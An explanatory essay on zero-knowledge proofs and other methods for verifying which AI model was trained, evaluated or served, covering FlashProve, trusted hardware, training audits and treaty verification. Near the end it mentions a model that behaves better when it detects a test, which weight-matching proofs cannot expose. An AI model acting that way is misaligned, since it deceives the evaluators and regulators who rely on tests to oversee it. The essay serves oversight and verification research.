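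Such mistakes have been common. In *SoK: What Don't We Know?*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in zk-SNARK systems reported between 2018 and 2024. They found that developers struggle to write correct constraints and often leave some out, and they warn against treating these systems as "just math".

Newer studies are still finding such bugs. *Lie to Me* (2026) presents a tool that feeds false values to the software that turns programs into constraints, to see whether it accepts them. It found 13 bugs in four such toolchains. Seven of the bugs affected soundness, and the toolchains' developers have fixed six of those.

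Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, have had similar trouble. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives an example in which a missing constraint lets the inputs 3 and 1 produce 7 as well as 4. In November 2026, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* reported 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs in production, all of which the maintainers confirmed and patched. Such flaws matter for ZkAudit because Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using a zkVM, RISC Zero, for the parts of an audit that happen outside the model.

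The constraints contain no secrets, so the owner can publish them and anyone can look for mistakes. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires, is a stronger remedy, but it can also miss mistakes. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities found in two encryption libraries despite formal verification, nine of them in code that the verification did not cover. Those libraries are not proof systems, but an audit would also combine verified and unverified code.

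Even with perfect constraints, a company could pass the audit with one model and serve its users another. To rule that out, the company would have to show that users' answers come from the committed weights, for instance with a proof of inference.

### Many small questions

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to an audit question, but an auditor can combine several answers to learn private information. Suppose a hospital trains a model on photographs of skin, each labelled with one of 23 diseases, as in the dermnet dataset. An auditor who has a photograph of a certain man asks whether it is in the training set, and the answer is yes. The auditor then asks whether its label is among the first twelve diseases on the list. Each question about the label can roughly halve the possibilities, so five are enough to identify the disease (2⁵ = 32). The auditor therefore learns the man's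 diagnosis after at most six valid proofs.

Recovering all 15,557 labels in dermnet would take at most 77,785 such questions. Recovering the pictures would be much harder, since an uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image contains about 1.2 million bits and each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Recovery would be faster with an F that returns long numbers.

The owner can refuse questions, but has to judge each one together with all the earlier ones, including those from other auditors who might share their results. It should also decide whether to refuse before it looks at the answer, because if it refuses only when the answer is "yes", a refusal reveals the answer.

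Another defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers so that they barely depend on any single record. This suits the demographic audit, where a small error in a percentage does little harm, but not the copyright audit, where the photographer wants to know about a single record and the noise would hide it. For the copyright audit, it would be better to limit who can ask. The photographer would show that the picture is hers and get one answer about it, at a threshold fixed in advance.

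### Twitter's recommender

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use Twitter, now called X, as their example of a full audit. The company published its recommendation code in 2023, but CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that the release lacked key parameters, model weights and data. Without these, a user who thought Twitter was hiding her posts could read the code but not calculate how it would rank them.

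With ZkAudit, Twitter could prove the quantile of a user's post while keeping the model's weights secret. But the model's inputs come from a database, and other software preprocesses them first. If Twitter fed in a false number of likes, the proof would certify a correct calculation on false data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore say that a full audit also needs proof that the data came from the database, for which they suggest a system called vSQL, and proof that the preprocessing was correct.

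X has since published much more. Its January 2026 release still lacked the final model and the weightings, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. In August X added the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the model behind the "For You" feed, along with the filters and the ranking coefficients. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists coefficients of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for a report. X multiplies each coefficient by the probability that the individual viewer will take that action, then adds the results.

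Suppose Phoenix predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 0.1% chance of a copied link and a 0.001% chance of a report. These contribute 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.0023, or about 0.038, to the score. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, which leaves about 0.028. Anyone can now do this arithmetic, but the coefficients don't reveal the trained weights that Phoenix uses to produce the probabilities.

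Publishing the trained weights would not settle the matter either, according to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, whom SpaceXAI invited to help with the release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that releasing the running weights alone could create a risk of fraud and would not even pin down which system had been released. Tang proposes three steps for AI releases in general:

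- The developer publishes a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's name.
- It records the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, with complete transcripts.
- It places the exact system in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance, so that the public can check the hash and the transcripts later.

Until the escrow opens, proofs of inference could show that the committed model produced particular outputs. This would address the worry that X runs something other than what it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk has promised a different check, in which outside reviewers compare the running system with the public code.

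The user with the hidden posts would need her F to cover X's safety labels and filters as well as Phoenix, with proofs that the labels came from X's real database. X filters posts by labels such as spam, and a labelled post can stay visible to the author's followers while disappearing from strangers' recommendations. An audit of Phoenix alone could therefore correctly show a high rank for a post that strangers never see.

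## Larger models, deployed models and the use of proofs in AI governance

A regulator may want to know how a company trained a model, and a buyer may want to know the results of a safety evaluation. Both may also want to know whether the deployed model is the one the company described. ZkAudit can prove claims about training and evaluations. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar approach for evaluations alone, in which a developer attaches proofs to its benchmark results so that users can verify them.

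Neither kind of proof covers the replies that users get. A provider can save money by sending requests to a smaller model, and an attacker who controls the server can alter the replies, so the replies need a separate proof of inference.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes such proofs. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

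The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as MobileNet v2. The provider works in two stages:

1. It encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. For each request, it records the steps of the computation and makes a zk-SNARK showing that these steps used the committed weights and led to the output.

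The user downloads about 6.5 megabytes once and then an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proofs use hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

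Much of the speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design. In each expert layer, a token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others, so it uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves that the model picked the right experts and that their computations were correct. The architecture is public, but the proof doesn't reveal which experts ran.

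Batching also speeds up proving. A single proof takes about 58 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU, but 24 proofs made together take about 223 seconds. Each covers 1,024 tokens, so the speed is 24 × 1,024/223, or about 110 tokens a second. Most of these tokens belong to the prompt. 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that each proof in the main test checks just one output token, the one that follows the prompt. When the team checked every token of the reply, proving took no measurably longer, but it covered about 39 reply tokens a second.

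The only earlier proof for Maverick came from an open-source system called VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof. It ran on a DGX Spark, a much less powerful desktop machine, so the software accounts for only part of the difference.

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested. The comparison covers only the time an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time than processing a prompt of the same length, so the ratio for a whole conversation may be lower.

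Twenty-four requests take 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds of GPU time each. A service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100s running constantly. It would produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs a day and need a new commitment every 16 days.

The provider sends the reply first and the proof later so that users don't have to wait. A user could therefore act on a tampered reply before noticing that no proof has arrived.

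### The model in the proof and the model on the server

FlashProve, like ZkAudit, works with whole numbers. The team converted public 4-bit weights into an integer model, whereas commercial services run in floating point. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that the two versions can produce different outputs, especially on long texts or when two candidate tokens have almost the same score. An honest provider would then be unable to prove a reply it had produced. The failure would also leak a little information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden internal values.

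Song proposes to leave the server's arithmetic unchanged and prove only a random sample of it, accepting each sampled block if it is within a permitted rounding error. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sampled block passes with probability at most ½, and 105 sampled blocks all pass with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times still succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁴¹.

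Song says that a provider that skips slightly less than half of the computation is within the limit and would pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105, since 0.9⁶⁹¹ is about 0.5¹⁰⁵, or 2^−105, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's fastest version took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that it is zero-knowledge is unfinished.

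FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for most long documents. Attestable, a start-up that launched in August, has a 16,000-token window but also rounds its matrix multiplications to integers, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Xia and colleagues list Attestable's speed as 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

A further difficulty is that FlashProve's user checks the proof against the input and output, but many commercial services add a system prompt that users never see. In Song's design, the provider also commits to this prompt.

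The code could also contain mistakes like those found in other proof systems. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster verifier for daily use is written in C++. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the two always agree.

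Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to check that the Lean statements mean what they should. The prover is not formally verified. A faulty prover can't get a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could fail on honest requests or leak information about the weights.

### From inference to training

Proofs of inference benefit from fixed weights. FlashProve's commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes, but it adds little time per request because millions of requests share it. Full training changes the weights at every step, so the prover would need a new commitment for each step. At 39 minutes each, a million commitments would take one machine 74 years.

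In training, the prover also has to cover the backward pass and the weight update. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. A mixture of experts also saves less in training than in inference. Each token uses few experts, but a batch of many thousands of tokens uses nearly all of them, so the update changes most of the model's weights.

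Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, illustrates the cost of proving a large training run. Published estimates put a run of this size at $60 million to $120 million. VeriLoRA's overhead for fine-tuning was about a thousandfold, and at that rate proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. Even at FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, it would cost $7.2 billion. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 67 days if each chip performs 400 trillion per second. At VeriLoRA's overhead, the proofs would occupy the same chips for more than 180 years.

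Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this expense comes from trying to prove everything. Their proposal, from June 2026, works as follows:

1. Before training, the company commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the architecture.
2. During training, its GPUs hash selected intermediate values at every step. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines.
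3. Once these records are fixed, an auditor picks steps at random. The company reruns each one from stored weights and proves, in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, that sampled values match the hashes and follow the committed procedure.

Without the network devices, a company could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened. In the strongest version, the auditor owns these devices, so the guarantee depends on physical security as well as cryptography. But the proof checks the floating-point arithmetic the chips actually performed, and the architecture stays secret.

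The proposal would cost the company an estimated 2–10% of its training budget. Most of that comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives identical results. This slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% on eight GPUs. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%, though the existing code adds more. The total excludes the work of making the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count separately.

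A deployable proof of concept is estimated to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Thirteen research and engineering problems remain open. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or traffic between GPUs inside one machine. These are large gaps, since many leading models are mixtures of experts and companies devote a growing share of their training to reinforcement learning.

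Sampling also limits what a proof can establish. If a company broke the rules in 1% of its training steps, 300 random checks would catch it 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it broke them in one step out of a million, the same checks would miss it 99.97% of the time. So an auditor could learn roughly how much computation a run used, but a company could still train on the photographer's pictures in a single step and probably not be caught.

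### Cheaper ways to check

Trusted execution environments require far less computation than proofs. When the protected area starts, the chip hashes the code and configuration loaded into it, adds a fresh random number from the verifier, and signs the resulting report. The verifier compares the hash with the approved version and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

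*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to an agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Auditors could confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, but applicants would not see the rules because they might try to game them. The design builds on attestable audits, which run a safety benchmark inside the protected area so that outsiders can check which model was tested on which benchmark. Bicakci stresses that the signature does not show whether a score is fair.

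Bicakci also judged in April 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs were too expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since handled a model with 400 billion parameters, but only with 1,024 tokens, which is too few for most grant applications.

The main weakness of the hardware approach is that it depends on the chip being secure. In May 2026, the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verification with over 100 researchers and engineers. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that users must trust the manufacturer and its handling of keys, and that the chip offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions of the approach are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

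Another option is to rerun a random sample of requests and compare the results. Each rerun takes about as much computation as the original, but GPUs don't always give the same answer twice, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype at the workshop that deals with such differences.

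Statistical checks need even less computation. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, and a verifier with a copy of the model checks whether the fingerprint is consistent with that copy. But Song points out that the verifier needs the weights, the full text and the random seed, which a closed model's customers don't have.

| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | Cost | What stays hidden |
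|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Nobody, if the cryptography and code are sound | 70–95 times ordinary inference | Weights, but not the architecture |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the hardware | Low | Weights and other data inside the protected area |
| Rerunning a sample | Whoever does the rerun | About one ordinary run per sampled request | Nothing from whoever does the rerun |
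| Fingerprints | Nobody, if the verifier has the model | Very low | Nothing from the verifier |

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compare full zero-knowledge proofs with trusted hardware, multi-party computation and proofs for a sample of requests. They conclude that full proofs are best suited to on-demand audits, where the alternatives can't match their confidentiality and integrity. For busy services, they describe IMMACULATE, a system that proves only randomly chosen requests and links the rest in a hash chain.

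FlashProve's figures support the same conclusion. Proving a benchmark of 1,000 short questions would take one H100 about 2.6 hours, which is practical for an annual audit, but proving all of a large service's traffic would take a dedicated data centre.

### Agreements between rival states

Two governments could agree that certain data centres may run approved models but not train new ones. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) connects FlashProve to proposals for such agreements. A company could prove that it had served a given number of requests with an approved model. But as 孙 notes, this can't rule out that it was also training another model. The proof also doesn't identify the chip that did the work, so the company could have run the requests elsewhere.

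An inspector would therefore have to account for the hardware itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes recording the traffic on the network cables of AI data centres. The inspected country would keep the records and give the inspectors only signed hashes. Inspectors could later pick records at random, and the country would have to feed those records into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there would rerun the work and release only an answer in an agreed format.

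Cankaya calls this rerunning "tentative plan A". Zero-knowledge proofs are plan B and would replace it if they mature and become the better choice. Trusted execution environments play no central part, because Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even the vendors' own governments.

The ranking makes sense given the budget. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If 1% of the computing time goes to checks, inspectors can rerun 10,000 out of a million requests but prove only about 139 at FlashProve's overhead. If 1% of the requests broke the agreement, inspectors would have about a 75% chance of catching at least one violation with the proofs, and would almost certainly catch one with the reruns.

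Even a 75% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, since it would face that risk every day. But inspectors would also need a way to tell whether a mismatch came from cheating, a faulty chip or a software error. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, and would deter little if a state could explain every mismatch away.

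The sealed facility is also hard to build, because it needs guards, trustworthy wiring and computers that neither side can use to steal secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids much of this difficulty, because the inspected country can make it on its own machines. If proving took a tenth of the resources, the same 1% budget would cover about 1,390 proofs per million requests, and the case for a sealed facility would be much weaker.

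Researchers at the May workshop also discussed sensors that measure power consumption. These show only roughly what a data centre is doing, so they reveal fewer commercial secrets, and they could help expose undeclared work. For the near term, the workshop's report singles out proof of which model version is running, which it considers feasible with current methods and useful to developers themselves, who want to detect tampering by insiders.

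### Audits required by law

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028. Auditors could use proofs to answer some of their questions under such a law, if those questions can be written as audit functions.

The computation used in training is a good candidate for an audit. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models with systemic risk and relies on developers to report their own totals. An audit function could reveal only whether a run exceeded the threshold, keeping the exact size of the model and dataset secret. The audit would cover only the runs that the company had committed to.

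Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify benchmark scores and whether a company evaluated the same weights that it now serves. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. A proof of inference would expose a company that swapped models after the test, but not a single model that behaves better when it detects a test, because the weights are the same in both cases.

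Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are harder to write down, because someone has to decide whether each reply counts as a refusal. The audit function could use a second model for this, but as with the classifier in the demographic audit, the auditor would have to check its classifications separately, for instance against those of human experts.

An auditor cannot determine whether a company's safety framework is adequate by computing a function of the data and weights. Adequacy depends on whether the framework covers the right dangers and sets sensible limits, and on whether managers would really delay a profitable release. The auditor has to read documents, interview staff and use professional judgement. Proofs can still support that work. If the framework requires a certain evaluation before release, the company can prove that it ran the evaluation on the released weights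 and obtained a particular score. The auditor can then concentrate on whether the evaluation was any good.
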